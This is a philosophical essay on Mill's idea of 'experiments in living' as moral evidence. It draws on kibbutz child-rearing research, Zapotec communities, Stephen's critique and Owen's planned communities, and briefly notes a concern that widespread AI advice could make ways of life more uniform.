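# Experiments in living: different ways of life as independent moral evidence

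## How a way of life can count as moral evidence

An experiment in living is a way of life that people try in practice, giving others some evidence of its worth. A way of life here means a lasting pattern of conduct, relationships and aims, whether of one person or a whole community. The phrase goes back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who in *On Liberty* (1859) wanted every society to have a rich variety of "experiments of living" on view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*. It rests on the claim that people learn what is good partly by living in different ways and comparing how those lives go. Philosophers, anthropologists and founders of planned communities have all relied on some version of this claim, but they disagree about how much such a comparison can prove. A newer worry is that if very many people take advice from the same few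 AI assistants, their lives may come to differ less, leaving less to compare.

The kibbutzim of Israel are a good first example. A kibbutz is a cooperative, democratically governed community, typically of 400 to 900 people. For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutzim had children sleep in a children's house, away from their parents, from infancy. Two night watchwomen, replaced every week, looked after all the children under twelve by making rounds and listening over intercoms. A few kibbutzim always had children sleep at home. By day, both kinds of kibbutz raised children in much the same way, in small groups with trained caregivers. They also belonged to the same few national movements, so they could hear how each other's arrangements were working. By the early 1990s, only 3 of the country's 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping, according to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*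 (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), a review of seventy years of research and practice.

People seem to have tried something, found it unsatisfactory and stopped. Working out whether they learned anything from it, and about what, takes longer.

### From a different life to a better-founded belief

Six things have to happen before one group's way of life can improve another group's moral beliefs. People have to live in more than one way (*variation*), and some of them have to give the unusual way a real try (*trial*). The trial has to make some difference to how lives go (*outcome*). A *report* of that outcome has to reach other people, who have to compare it with how things went elsewhere (*comparison*). Finally, others have to notice the result, believe it and act on it (*uptake*). A failure at any step undermines the later ones, though failures at different steps look quite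 different.

Variation is the easiest requirement to take for granted. Aviezer and colleagues cite a worldwide sample of 183 societies, none of which had infants sleep away from their parents. Comparing those societies could not have shown how sleeping away from parents affects children. People also tend not to notice when variation is missing, because a custom that everybody shares looks like a fact of nature.

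A trial can be a poor test of a plan because people carried out only part of it. The founders of the kibbutzim meant collective child care to free women for work on equal terms, while men took on a share of the nurturing. Aviezer and colleagues conclude that it failed to free women from child care as their main responsibility. But kibbutz men never took up the caregiving jobs, though as fathers they spent more time with their infants than other Israeli fathers did. So the disappointing result is evidence about what the kibbutzim did, and only weak evidence about what they had planned. Defenders of failed utopias often argue this way, and often too readily, because the failure of willing and committed people to carry out a plan over seventy years is also evidence about the plan.

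Outcomes have to appear soon enough to inform people's choices, and they have to come from the way of life, not from something else that changed with it. Sleep is a useful case because it responds within months. One study in the same review used movement sensors to record children aged one to six while they slept communally, and again a year later when they slept at home. They slept badly in the children's houses, but at home they slept about as well as children raised in ordinary families, even though the family apartments were overcrowded. They were also a year older, which may explain a little of the improvement. Effects that take a generation to appear are much harder to use, because they come too late for the people whose choices they might have changed.

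Someone then has to report what happened, and look in the right place. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, watched mothers teach their infants a playful task and found no difference between infants who slept communally and those who slept at home. A difference appeared only in the Strange Situation, a standard procedure in which the mother twice leaves the infant for three minutes and observers score how the infant greets her when she returns. A casual visitor who saw mothers and infants only at play would have missed this difference.

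People can give misleading accounts of themselves without meaning to deceive. In Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, anthropologists have studied two towns of the Zapotec, an indigenous people, under the invented names La Paz and San Andrés. Parents in San Andrés hit their children far more often, and the town is more violent. The people of La Paz tell anyone who asks that nobody fights there, and they flatly deny hostile intent even when their behaviour vents deep anger. Peaceful Societies' *Zapotec of La Paz Village*, an overview of this research, describes this denial as one way the town keeps the peace, because it stops quarrels from growing. The denial also makes the townspeople's own accounts unreliable evidence of how peaceful they are.

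The anthropologist Douglas Fry therefore observed people's behaviour as well as questioning them. For *Respect for the Rights of Others Is Peace* (1992), he observed 48 children aged three to eight and found significant differences between the towns in both real and playful aggression. He also saw adults beat children on 11 occasions in San Andrés, but saw only two threats and no beatings in La Paz, according to Peaceful Societies. Historical homicide rates show the same pattern, at 3.4 a year per 100,000 people in La Paz and 18.1 in San Andrés. But La Paz has fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, so its rate amounts to roughly one killing every fifteen years and is based on only a handful of events.

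Fry thinks that what children learn from adults helps to keep La Paz gentler than San Andrés from one generation to the next. If the reports are sound, they support him, because the children in each town behave much as the adults do. But the comparison can't show whether La Paz's gentler upbringing created the difference in the first place, because the towns also differ in other ways. In its summary of his article, Peaceful Societies notes that farmers in San Andrés own less land. Women in La Paz have earned money from pottery for generations, which may have won them respect. The men of San Andrés worked in nearby mines, which brought in outsiders. With only two towns and at least four possible causes, even careful observation can't separate the effect of upbringing from the others.

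The kibbutz study did better because its two groups were otherwise so alike. Sagi and colleagues studied 23 infants from communal-sleeping kibbutzim and 25 from home-sleeping ones, with each infant from a different infants' house. They compared the mothers' age, schooling and job satisfaction, the infants' temperament, and the quality of daytime care. They found only one difference, which was that mothers of home sleepers went away without their child more often, and further tests indicated that this did not explain the result. In the Strange Situation, 80 percent of the home sleepers showed secure attachment to their mothers, meaning that the mother's return calmed them, compared with 48 percent of the communal sleepers. A newer scoring scheme lowered the figures to 60 and 26 percent, but the gap remained.

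A selection effect could still be distorting the result, because the people observed may not be a fair sample of those the conclusion is about. Perhaps the kibbutzim that switched early had more child-focused members. Sagi and colleagues answer that the communal kibbutzim in their sample all voted to change within two years of the study, and that many had waited mainly because they could not afford bigger apartments. That is a reasonable reading of the movement's history, though they did not measure it. The sample was also small, with forty-eight infants.

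People can also adopt a different way of life for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Kibbutz members had voiced doubts about communal sleeping for children since the 1950s, but the change gathered speed as kibbutzim grew richer, built larger homes and raised a generation less attached to the founding ideology. Women led the campaign. The careful study came out in 1994, when nearly all kibbutzim had already switched, though parents already had evidence from their own nightly experience. The South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents* reported that the last holdout, Baram, also voted to let its children sleep at home.

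Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, go further and argue that the practice was bound to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. In their favour, kibbutzim kept abandoning it in the 1980s, even though many were in serious economic trouble and had to take on heavy obligations to pay for the building work. But it is easy to call an outcome inevitable after it has happened. The spread of a verdict is weak evidence that it is correct, and a correct verdict may not spread at all. La Paz and San Andrés have stayed different for generations despite being within easy reach of each other, and one La Paz man concluded from the contrast that his neighbours were barbarians.

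### Feasible, good, or just

The record of a way of life, even if reliable, might be evidence about whether people can live that way at all, whether it is good for those who do, or whether it is just to others. The answers to these questions can differ, and arguments about experiments in living often shift from one question to another without anyone noticing.

A single case can be most useful as evidence of what is feasible. When the kibbutzim began, prominent psychologists held that very young children were too self-centred, or too jealous of adult attention, to gain anything from life in a group, but kibbutz toddlers were skilled at playing together. One good example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, whereas proving such a claim is harder because another group might always succeed under other conditions.

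Whether communal upbringing was good for the children is less clear than the attachment figures suggest. Researchers followed up most of an earlier group of kibbutz infants at the age of five. A secure bond with the caregiver in infancy predicted empathy and independence in kindergarten, while the bond with the parents had no significant relation to either. Another study in the same review found that preschoolers who slept communally were worse at solving problems but more self-reliant in daily routines. These measurements don't determine how much each outcome should count. Founders who wanted children fit for communal life would have weighed the outcomes differently from an attachment theorist, and even the choice of what to measure reflects a view of what matters in childhood.

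Justice raises a further difficulty, because a way of life can suit everyone who leads it and still wrong outsiders who bear its costs, or suit most of its members at the expense of a few. In the kibbutzim, which were founded on equality, women did the caregiving jobs and kept the night watch, and the infants had no vote. An observer can establish who did the work, but calling the arrangement unfair requires a principle about what people owe each other, and whether experience can test such a principle is disputed. For Mill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a claim about which outcomes are good does not yet settle what anyone is obliged to do. But *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024) describes the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's view that experiments in living, especially large ones, can explore what is right as well as what is good, because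 diverse people discover new terms on which to live together. Someone who disagrees with Muldoon could accept every finding about infants' sleep and still deny that any of it bears on justice.

### Witnesses who read the same newspaper

People usually want to appeal to more than one comparison, such as when dozens of communities, or most of the world's cultures, seem to agree on something. This agreement is stronger evidence than a single comparison if the cases are independent.

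Three neighbours tell a woman that the bridge out of town has closed. If each of them walked down to the river and looked, she has three reports, and they can all be wrong only if three people made separate mistakes. If all three read it in the morning newspaper, she has only one report. The newspaper may well be right, but the second and third neighbours add nothing to it. Ludwig Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and he compares checking one memory against another, untested memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the news in it is true.

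Two pieces of evidence are independent, then, when neither was copied from the other and no shared source would make them agree whether or not they are true. The neighbours who walked to the river also agree because of something they share, the closed bridge, but this is the kind of agreement one hopes for, because it depends on the bridge being closed. Most cases fall in between, as when a neighbour reads the paper and then glances at the river from her window. Statisticians have a formula for the effective sample size, the number of fully independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand.

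The kibbutzim with children's houses drew on the same socialist and Zionist principles and took guidance from the same three national movements, and their educators relied on the same psychoanalytic theory. Their widespread belief that communal sleeping was good for children therefore counts for little more than one opinion. The babies' reactions are more independent evidence, because infants in one house did not copy their distress from infants in another. A community can add evidence by repeating another's trial, as a laboratory does when it reruns an experiment, but not by merely repeating another's verdict. Even the babies' reactions were not wholly independent, though. Insecure infants in Israel, in towns as well as kibbutzim, mostly showed the same anxious, clinging pattern, and Sagi and colleagues suspected some unexplored influence common to Israeli society.

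### When people and machines learn from each other

AI assistants get their values from the enormous body of text people have written and from people's judgments of which answers are better. Many of those people also ask assistants for advice, such as how to settle a quarrel or bring up a child, and what they later write and prefer can help train the next generation of assistants. Suppose that after several rounds the assistants and their users agree that infants should sleep near their parents. They may both be right, but they would also agree if one side had started with a bias and the other had absorbed it. Their agreement therefore doesn't amount to two independent sources, just as two newspapers that cite each other for the same story don't.

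Coherentism faces a similar problem. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, and the standard reply, the isolation objection, is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have no contact with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reports that most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience.

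Lived outcomes might play the same role here. Children who slept communally in the kibbutz study cried about ten times a week, whatever their parents had read about child rearing. Such a result doesn't come from people and machines exchanging opinions, so it can contradict both. However, only the outcome itself has this advantage. People may use an AI assistant to write the report and draw the comparison, and they may ask one whether to try an unusual way of life in the first place. If the answers lead to homogenization, a fall in the variety of ways people think and live, there may be no alternatives, such as communal children's houses, left to compare with.

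## Mill's argument for letting people try different lives, 1859

Mill believed that English lives were growing more alike and that people had little time left to resist. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions and institutions by how well they promote human happiness (*Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He therefore had to show that the freedom to live differently makes people happier, or at least helps them learn what would make them happy. The third chapter of *On Liberty* gives three reasons for thinking so. Only one is about evidence, and Mill uses it to show readers who don't want liberty for themselves what they would gain from other people's liberty.

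### From opinions to conduct

Mill's argument about evidence starts from human error. People are fallible and most of their truths are only half-truths, he writes, so they do better to hear opposing opinions than to agree too early. He says the same holds for conduct. This is plausible because a settled way of life rests on beliefs about what makes people happy or what women are suited for, and these can be as mistaken as any others. Mill concludes that while people remain imperfect, they need different experiments of living as well as different opinions. He thinks anyone who wants to try an unusual way of life should be free to do so, because its worth has to be "proved practically".

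The case for free opinion may not justify equal freedom of conduct. Someone can hear the argument for communal living and reject it in an evening, but trying it may take ten years and harm other people. Mill partly accepts this. He says actions should not be as free as opinions, and he claims freedom only for what people do at their own risk. He would let a newspaper call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but he would not let a speaker say so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

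Mill's limit on liberty leaves out some of the most informative experiments. In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, he reserves full liberty for conduct that affects nobody else, or only adults of ordinary understanding who accept it. The children's houses of the kibbutzim involved infants, so his principle would not have given the founders a right to set them up, though it would not have condemned them either. Once conduct affects other people's interests, Mill thinks society should ask whether interfering would do more good than harm. He wanted variety in schooling, and in the last chapter he says that if state schools exist at all, they should be one among many competing experiments.

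Mill thinks that arguing for a different way of living may not be enough, because people are bad at seeing the use of anything original until they encounter it. They usually first notice a fault in their own way of living, or the chance to combine its merits with those of another, when they meet someone unlike themselves. He says that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. His argument also needs a premise that he leaves mostly unstated, which is that nobody can reliably identify those few people in advance. Otherwise a society could license the promising experimenters and restrain everyone else.

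### What a custom is evidence of

Mill thinks it would be absurd to live as if experience had never shown one way of life to be preferable to another. He treats other people's customs as "presumptive evidence" of what their experience has taught them, so he thinks they deserve some deference. But he gives three reasons not to follow a custom just because it exists. First, the people who formed it may have had too narrow an experience, or may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but the custom may not suit a person of unusual character or in unusual circumstances. Third, even when a custom is both good and suitable, someone who follows it merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in telling better from worse, an ability that Mill says grows stronger only with use, like a muscle.

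Mill means the third defect as a point about character, but it also bears on the evidence. If a million people keep a custom only because their parents did, they have not tested it against any alternative, and their number adds little evidence beyond whatever experience first led people to adopt it. They are like the neighbours who all read about the bridge in the same newspaper. Their long survival shows that people can live with the custom, but falls well short of showing that it is the best available.

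Mill calls liberty the only unfailing source of improvement, because it allows "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". They are only possible centres, since free people can still copy each other. Mill complains that his contemporaries, even in matters that concern nobody else, ask what people of their rank and income usually do, until they have no inclination left except for what is customary. If they imitate each other this much, a country of twenty million free people might provide only as much evidence about how to live as a few dozen independent lives.

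### Individuality and fit

The first of Mill's other two arguments is that individuality is part of a good life. He asks the reader to imagine machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. Mill thinks replacing people with these machines would be a considerable loss, because what people are like matters as well as what they do. He says he could have ended the chapter there.

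This argument would hold even if nobody learned anything from anyone else's life. It can even conflict with the argument from evidence. A government that assigned families to different ways of life by lottery would get excellent evidence, because the lottery would remove most of the selection effects, but the families would have no choice in how they lived.

Mill's other argument is that different people need different lives. He observes that a man can't get a coat or boots to fit him unless somebody makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thinks a life is harder to fit than a coat. The same way of life that keeps one person's faculties in their best order crushes another's.

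If that is right, one person's result is weaker evidence for another person. Suppose a woman is thinking of giving up city life to live alone in the country. She thinks it equally likely that such a life suits 70 percent of people or only 30 percent, so she puts her own chance of thriving at 50 percent. Then a friend tries it and thrives. She should now be 70 percent confident that the life suits most people, but her own chance of thriving has risen only to 58 percent. Even if thousands of strangers tried it and 70 percent of them did well, her own chance would rise only to 70 percent. If people were all alike, so that country life suited either everybody or nobody, her friend's success would have shown that it suited her too. To predict her own result with more confidence, she has to find people who resemble her in the ways that affect whether someone thrives there, and she may not know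 what those are.

Mill's argument that different lives suit different people changes what experiments in living are for. He says he wants wide scope for uncustomary things so that people can see in time which of them deserve to become customs, and this assumes that a result for some will hold for most. His comparison of lives to coats in a warehouse assumes instead that no single one will fit everyone. The two ideas are compatible if he applies them to different parts of life. Nearly all infants may sleep better at home, for example, while adults differ a great deal in how much company they want. But Mill gives no method for telling which parts are which, and someone who has just found happiness in an unusual life is likely to overestimate how many others would find it there.

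### Who can say which life went better

Somebody has to judge even a clear outcome. Mill gives a rule for this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he asks how one pleasure can be better than another in kind, and not just greater in amount. He answers that we should consult people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is of higher quality. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill applies the rule to whole modes of existence as well as to single pleasures, so it can serve as his way of judging the results of experiments in living.

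The test's appeal is clear in the case of the kibbutz, where mothers who had put their children to bed in the children's house and later at home could compare the two better than a visiting psychologist or mothers who had known only one. The test also fits Mill's claim in *On Liberty* that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Because Mill tells the judges to set moral obligation aside, their verdict is about what is good for the people living that way and leaves open whether it is fair to others.

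But few people live two whole lives, and the first changes the person who judges the second. Mill's own theory of psychology makes this problem worse. He held that a miser first wants money for what it will buy and then, through habit, comes to want it for itself, even when this reduces his own pleasure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In the same way, someone who has spent twenty years in a monastery may prefer monastic life because it is better or because he has come to want it through habit, and we can't tell which from his preference alone.

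Mill noticed a version of this problem. Many people who enjoyed poetry or ideas when young drift into idle pleasures later, which seems to show that people who have known both prefer idleness. He replies that the taste for higher things is easily lost without use, so these people can no longer judge. He may well be right about some of them, but this reply lets him dismiss people's testimony because of what they prefer. A defender of idleness could argue just as easily that scholars have lost the capacity to enjoy doing nothing. Avoiding this requires some sign of lost capacity other than the preference itself, such as whether people who take up reading again come to enjoy it.

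The majority rule is also hard to reconcile with the argument from fit. If 70 percent of qualified judges prefer town life to country life, the other 30 percent need not be mistaken. The test then shows which life suits more of the judges, but someone choosing between the two would want to know which judges are most like her.

### Mormon polygamy

Mill ends chapter 4 with the Mormons, followers of a new American religion that allowed men to have several wives. A mob had killed their founder, and their neighbours had driven them into a remote desert. Many people in Britain openly said it would be right to send an expedition against them, and one writer proposed a "civilizade", a crusade on behalf of civilisation. Mill disapproved of polygamy as deeply as anyone. He thought it violated the principle of liberty because it tightened the restrictions on women while releasing men from equal obligations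 to them.

Mill still opposed forcing the Mormons to give up polygamy. He argued that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as women entered any other kind, and that the Mormons had not asked other countries to recognise the marriages. He thought strangers thousands of miles away had no right to intervene as long as the Mormons attacked nobody, anyone unhappy could leave, and the wives did not ask for outside help. He would let opponents send missionaries to preach against polygamy and use fair means to resist its spread at home.

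Mill does not suggest that the Mormons might teach the world anything about marriage, and by his own account the wives' consent would be poor evidence for polygamy. He says that women learn from the common customs of the world that marriage is the one thing they need, so it is understandable that many would rather be one of several wives than no wife at all. That choice shows how plural marriage compares with being single in a society that has little use for single women, but not how it compares with an equal marriage or an independent life. Some Mormon women had known both monogamy and polygamy and would have qualified as competent judges, but they had grown up with the same teaching.

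Mill makes freedom to leave a condition of tolerating the Mormons, and that freedom would also improve the evidence about their way of life. If most people stay when they could easily leave, that is some sign that the life suits them, but their staying is hardly evidence if they can't leave. Mill asks for "perfect freedom of departure" but doesn't consider how hard it would be for a wife with five children and no money of her own to cross a desert. So he had a reasonable case for leaving the Mormons alone, but he could not have concluded much from their apparent satisfaction.

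### Stephen's attack

Mill anticipated the objection that laws against drunkenness or gambling don't prevent any new experiment in living, because people have tried these things since the beginning of the world and experience has condemned them. On this view, a truth about how to live should count as established after enough time. Mill answers that society has a person's whole childhood in which to teach better habits. He adds that a bad example does more good than harm, because if the conduct is ruinous, onlookers will see the ruin. That is optimistic, since the damage may come late or stay hidden at home. His main answer is that the public is a poor judge of what experience shows. When a majority interferes in private life, it seldom considers anything except how outrageous it is for people to behave differently from itself. Mill can therefore accept that experience might settle such questions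 while denying that a majority can tell when it has.

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and journalist who had served on the Viceroy's Council in India, pressed the objection much harder. He had admired *On Liberty* when it came out, but he attacked it at length in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). His brother, Leslie Stephen, later called the book essentially a criticism of Mill from the older utilitarian point of view. Mill and Fitzjames Stephen therefore agreed that the standard was human happiness, and much of their quarrel was about what experience had already shown.

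Stephen thought that most people, left to themselves, sink into idleness instead of developing. Law & Liberty's *A Victorian Case for Ordered Liberty* quotes his judgement that Mill had "formed too favourable an estimate of human nature". He thought people meet moral standards mainly because their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't, and that this disapproval restrains far more conduct than the criminal law does. Stuart Warner (1993), in *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty*, quotes him as saying that the custom of regarding certain conduct with aversion "is the essence of morality". If so, a rule that protected private conduct from the pressure of opinion would dismantle morality. Stephen wanted people to weigh liberty against compulsion case by case, guided by experience, with no general principle in favour of either.

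He also denied that variety is valuable in itself. A nation of sober people, he wrote, would be happier and more progressive than one in which half the people were habitual drunkards, though it would be less diversified. As a point about evidence this is correct. People in very many places have already drunk heavily, with similar results, so we don't need more people to do it to learn its effects.

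The best reply to Stephen is that his method depends on evidence that people could not gather under his restraints. To weigh liberty against compulsion in a particular case, we need to know what happens under each, and we can't know that if disapproval has kept almost everyone from trying something. His views on women are an example. According to Warner, Stephen held that men had greater intellectual force and vigour of character than women, and that the law, especially marriage law, should treat the sexes differently. He thought experience plainly showed this. Mill had already answered in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody can know the nature of the two sexes while people have seen them only in their present relation to each other. No society had given women the same education and openings as men for long enough to find out, so Stephen was relying entirely on experience of women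 living under unequal conditions.

Drunkenness and the subordination of women thus lead to different conclusions, because they differ in whether people have had a real chance to live otherwise. This distinction only partly helps Mill, because it does not support the general rule against social pressure that he wanted. In his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick found Stephen wilfully paradoxical and often inconsistent, but credited him with finding the right arguments against *On Liberty*. Mill died in May 1873, two months after Stephen's book appeared, and did not answer it in print.

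Some of the dispute is about how much disapproval Mill allows. He says people may avoid a man whose conduct they dislike and warn others against him, so long as they don't set out to punish him. Kyle Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, points out that if traditional people have the same right to express their individuality as mavericks do, their avoidance and warnings can put a good deal of pressure on the mavericks. Swan also suggests that this pressure may do the maverick good, since resisting it builds the strength of character Mill admired.

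Contempt for unusual ways of life distorts the evidence about them. If only the toughest or most desperate people will put up with their neighbours' contempt, how they fare is weak evidence of how an average person would fare living the same way. The contempt can also cause some of the unhappiness that onlookers blame on the way of life.

### Freedom and a variety of situations

Even a society that sided with Mill against Stephen might run out of experiments, because free people who have all grown up in the same circumstances may all choose the same way of life. Mill's explanation drew on Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman whose words he used as the motto of *On Liberty*. Humboldt held that human development requires both freedom and a variety of situations. Variety can also exist without freedom, since a caste society may contain many ways of life that nobody is free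 to leave.

Mill thought the variety of situations in England was diminishing every day. Different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in almost different worlds, but now they read, heard and saw the same things and went to the same places. He expected this to continue because education was giving people common influences and a common stock of facts, and better communications were putting people in distant places in touch and keeping them moving from one place to another. Commerce was also spreading the same ambitions through every class, and political reform was bringing high and low ranks closer together. He thought the rule of public opinion was the most powerful cause, because without a strong group that stands apart from the majority, nobody has both the means and the motive to protect people who live differently. People took their opinions from men much like themselves,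 who wrote on the spur of the moment in the newspapers.

Mill says that modern conformity rules out being different but allows change, "provided all change together". Everyone must dress like everyone else, though the fashion may change twice a year. Mill infers that such changes have nothing to do with beauty or convenience, because the same idea of beauty would not strike the whole world at one moment and lose its hold on everyone at another. He treats simultaneous change as a sign of copying. The inference is good for fashion, but it can fail when a real discovery reaches everyone at once. Simultaneous change also leaves nobody to compare with. If every family in a country changes how it brings up children in the same decade, any later improvement could equally come from better food or smaller families.

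Several of the causes on Mill's list also help people learn from one another. Railways and newspapers make lives more alike, but they also spread news of how unusual lives turned out. Mill partly acknowledges this when he credits Europe's progress to its many different paths and to each nation eventually accepting the good the others offered.

Mill supports his forecast with impressions, such as Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that Frenchmen had come to resemble each other more than in the previous generation, and not with measurements. It is also hard to judge whether the forecast has held up, because variety between groups can shrink while variety within them grows. A Durham miner and a Wiltshire farmhand of 1859 led very different lives, but neither had much choice about how to live. Their descendants may watch the same programmes and still have more say over whether to marry, what to believe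 and where to live.

Mill's last warning is about what would now be called lock-in. He says that if people wait to resist uniformity until it is nearly complete, they will come to see every departure from it as immoral or even monstrous, because people who no longer see diversity soon become unable to conceive of it.

### The "stationary" East

Mill points to Asia to show where uniformity leads. He claims that most of the world, including "the whole East", has no history, properly speaking, because custom there is the final authority. China is his warning example. It had wise founders and an admirable system for giving posts of honour to those who had best absorbed their wisdom. As a result, Mill argues, its people became all alike and the country stayed the same for thousands of years. He adds that any further improvement would have to come from foreigners.

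Mill had worked for thirty-five years at the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and in the opening chapter of *On Liberty* he excludes what he calls "backward states of society" from the principle of liberty. That is hard to reconcile with his later remark, about the Mormons, that no community has a right to force another to be civilised. He was also wrong about China. Over the centuries he dismisses as stationary, the Chinese invented printing and paper money and changed their dynasties, religions and system of landholding more than once. When the book appeared, the Taiping rebels were conducting an experiment in living that was probably bolder than any in Europe. They held the city of Nanjing, where they had founded a kingdom with its own version of Christianity and tried keeping goods in a common treasury and housing men and women apart.

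Mill's core argument does not depend on China, because uniformity leaves people nothing to compare. Without that example, though, he loses his main historical support for a stronger claim, that variety made Europe improve and that Europe would stop improving if it lost that variety. He also discards useful evidence. The nations of Europe shared a religion and much of their law, and they had copied from one another for centuries, so for an English reader the more independent cases were often in Asia. Even if Mill had been right about China, it differed from Europe in far more than variety, and in *A System of Logic* (1843) he had himself called this kind of comparison between whole societies inconclusive.

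## Planned communities and the difficulty of comparing societies, from 1825

Mill argues in *A System of Logic* that experience alone could never prove that a policy such as banning foreign goods must enrich a country. Politicians in his day liked to argue that such bans must work, because England had banned foreign goods and grown rich. If Mill was right, comparing the ways of life of whole societies looks hopeless too. Yet he also argued for decades that socialists deserved a chance to test their schemes in practice. People had already begun to do so, most famously in 1825, when the British mill owner Robert Owen bought a town in Indiana and invited the public to live there as equals.

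### Two nations and a tariff

The most conclusive method Mill knew was the Method of Difference. An investigator finds two cases alike in every respect except one, and if the outcomes differ, that difference must be responsible. To test tariffs this way, we would need two nations with the same resources, habits, opinions and laws, except that one protects its industry and the other trades freely. Mill thinks no such pair could exist, even in principle. Two nations that agreed in everything except their commercial policy, he writes, "would agree also in that". Nations adopt tariffs for reasons, such as powerful manufacturers or hostile neighbours, and these could affect a nation's wealth whatever its tariff.

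Mill also considers a weaker version, which compares a protectionist nation with two free-trading ones that each resemble it in different ways. Suppose the protectionist nation is richer than the other two and has good harbours and plenty of coal, while one free trader has only the harbours and the other only the coal. The tariff need not explain the difference in wealth, because a nation may need both harbours and coal to become rich.

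An investigator using the Method of Agreement instead looks for cases that share an outcome and only one earlier circumstance, and takes that circumstance to be the cause. Mill imagines several prosperous nations with nothing else in common except their tariffs, and says that even this would prove practically nothing. The method is reliable only if an effect has one possible cause, but nations grow rich in many ways. One may owe its wealth to its soil and another to its schools, and the tariff may have held both back.

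Statisticians now call the main problem confounding. A confounder affects both whether a society adopts a practice and how well that society does, so the two can be correlated even if the practice has no effect. Imagine that industrial countries grow by 3 percent a year and farming countries by 1 percent, with or without tariffs, and that only the industrial countries have tariffs. The countries with tariffs will grow three times as fast, although the tariffs have no effect on growth. Adding a hundred more countries of the same kind would make the mistaken conclusion that tariffs speed growth look better supported.

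Mill is right that any difference in policy must have a cause, but he goes too far in inferring that this cause will bring further differences that affect prosperity. If two similar towns adopt different rules because each settled a tied vote by tossing a coin, the coin tosses affect their people's prosperity only through the rules. Modern experimenters use lotteries for this reason. Researchers who can't hold a lottery look for a natural experiment, in which some accident has assigned the policies much as a lottery would.

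Mill's solution was to work out the effects of a policy from the laws of human nature and then check the result against history. This may work for tariffs, where he could assume that merchants prefer more money to less. It helps less with experiments in living, because the dispute is often about what people are like under unfamiliar arrangements.

### Trials on a moderate scale

In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill wrote that every variety of socialism had a just claim to an "opportunity of trial". Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* identifies three conditions he attached. People had to join voluntarily, the trial had to be on a moderate scale, and a successful scheme was to spread by example. Mill thought such trials would put only the participants at risk.

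Mill returned to the subject in *Chapters on Socialism* (1879), which he left unfinished at his death. He separates socialists who wanted to build self-governing villages from revolutionaries who wanted to seize a whole country's industry at once. He accuses the revolutionaries of staking other people's lives on an opinion they had never tested. But he thinks a village of two to four thousand people would be easier to run than many companies. McCabe argues in *Mill and Socialism* (2012) that Mill could call himself a socialist without giving up his commitment to liberty because the socialism he had in mind was cooperative and people could try it piece by piece.

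Mill also predicted how a community with equal incomes would fare. Ordinary members would work at least as well as hired labourers, because their comrades would be watching and would lose by their laziness. Management would be worse, since the ablest people would have little reason to take on the worry for the same share as everyone else. Members would quarrel over who did the unpleasant work and how to educate the children, and since they could no longer compete for money, they would compete more bitterly for influence.

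Small trials avoid some of Mill's objection to comparing nations, because communities in the same country share a government, a market and often a climate, and there can be dozens of them. But the members introduce a new difference, since people who volunteer for a commune are unlike those who don't. Mill knew this, and expected squabbles to be mild at first among select people who badly wanted the experiment to succeed. He thought that for the present only "the élite of mankind" could make socialist schemes work.

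Because of this selection effect, when enthusiasts succeed with common property, we learn that some people can live that way, but little about whether their neighbours could. If even enthusiasts fail, the prospects for everyone else look worse, provided that the enthusiasts really were better suited to the life. Mill adds that existing society trains people badly for communism, and that perhaps only a communist community could train them well. If so, a fair trial would have to last long enough to include people who had grown up in it.

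Small trials also can't show what would happen if everybody lived in the same way. A commune of three hundred people can sell its grain at the market price and use the county court, and its members can compare their share with wages in the next town. A wholly communist country would have no such prices to consult and no such wages to draw people away, so the commune might do either better or worse than the country would.

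### New Lanark and New Harmony

Owen became known for his work at New Lanark, a Scottish mill village, where he improved the workers' housing, opened schools and kept young children out of the mill. He called this an experiment and said it had proved principles "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances". Schliesser notes that the mill was immensely profitable, but that Owen published neither his methods nor his data.

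The villagers had come for work and housing, and had no say in Owen's principles. Without a record of who left, we can't tell how far Owen improved the people he had and how far he replaced them. The cotton trade was also booming in those years, so the profits may not have come from his reforms. Even if they did, they show only that treating workers better made money for their employer. It is harder to find out what the workers thought of the strict supervision that came with the better treatment.

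The members of New Harmony, in Indiana, chose to come. Owen invited almost anyone who was willing, and some eight or nine hundred people arrived within months. They adopted common property early in 1826, rewrote their constitution repeatedly, split into factions and gave up the scheme in 1827. Owen's son Robert Dale Owen, who lived there, later blamed the failure on the mix of sincere believers, idlers and a few swindlers. That explanation protects his family's reputation, but it is also what we would expect from Mill's argument about select populations.

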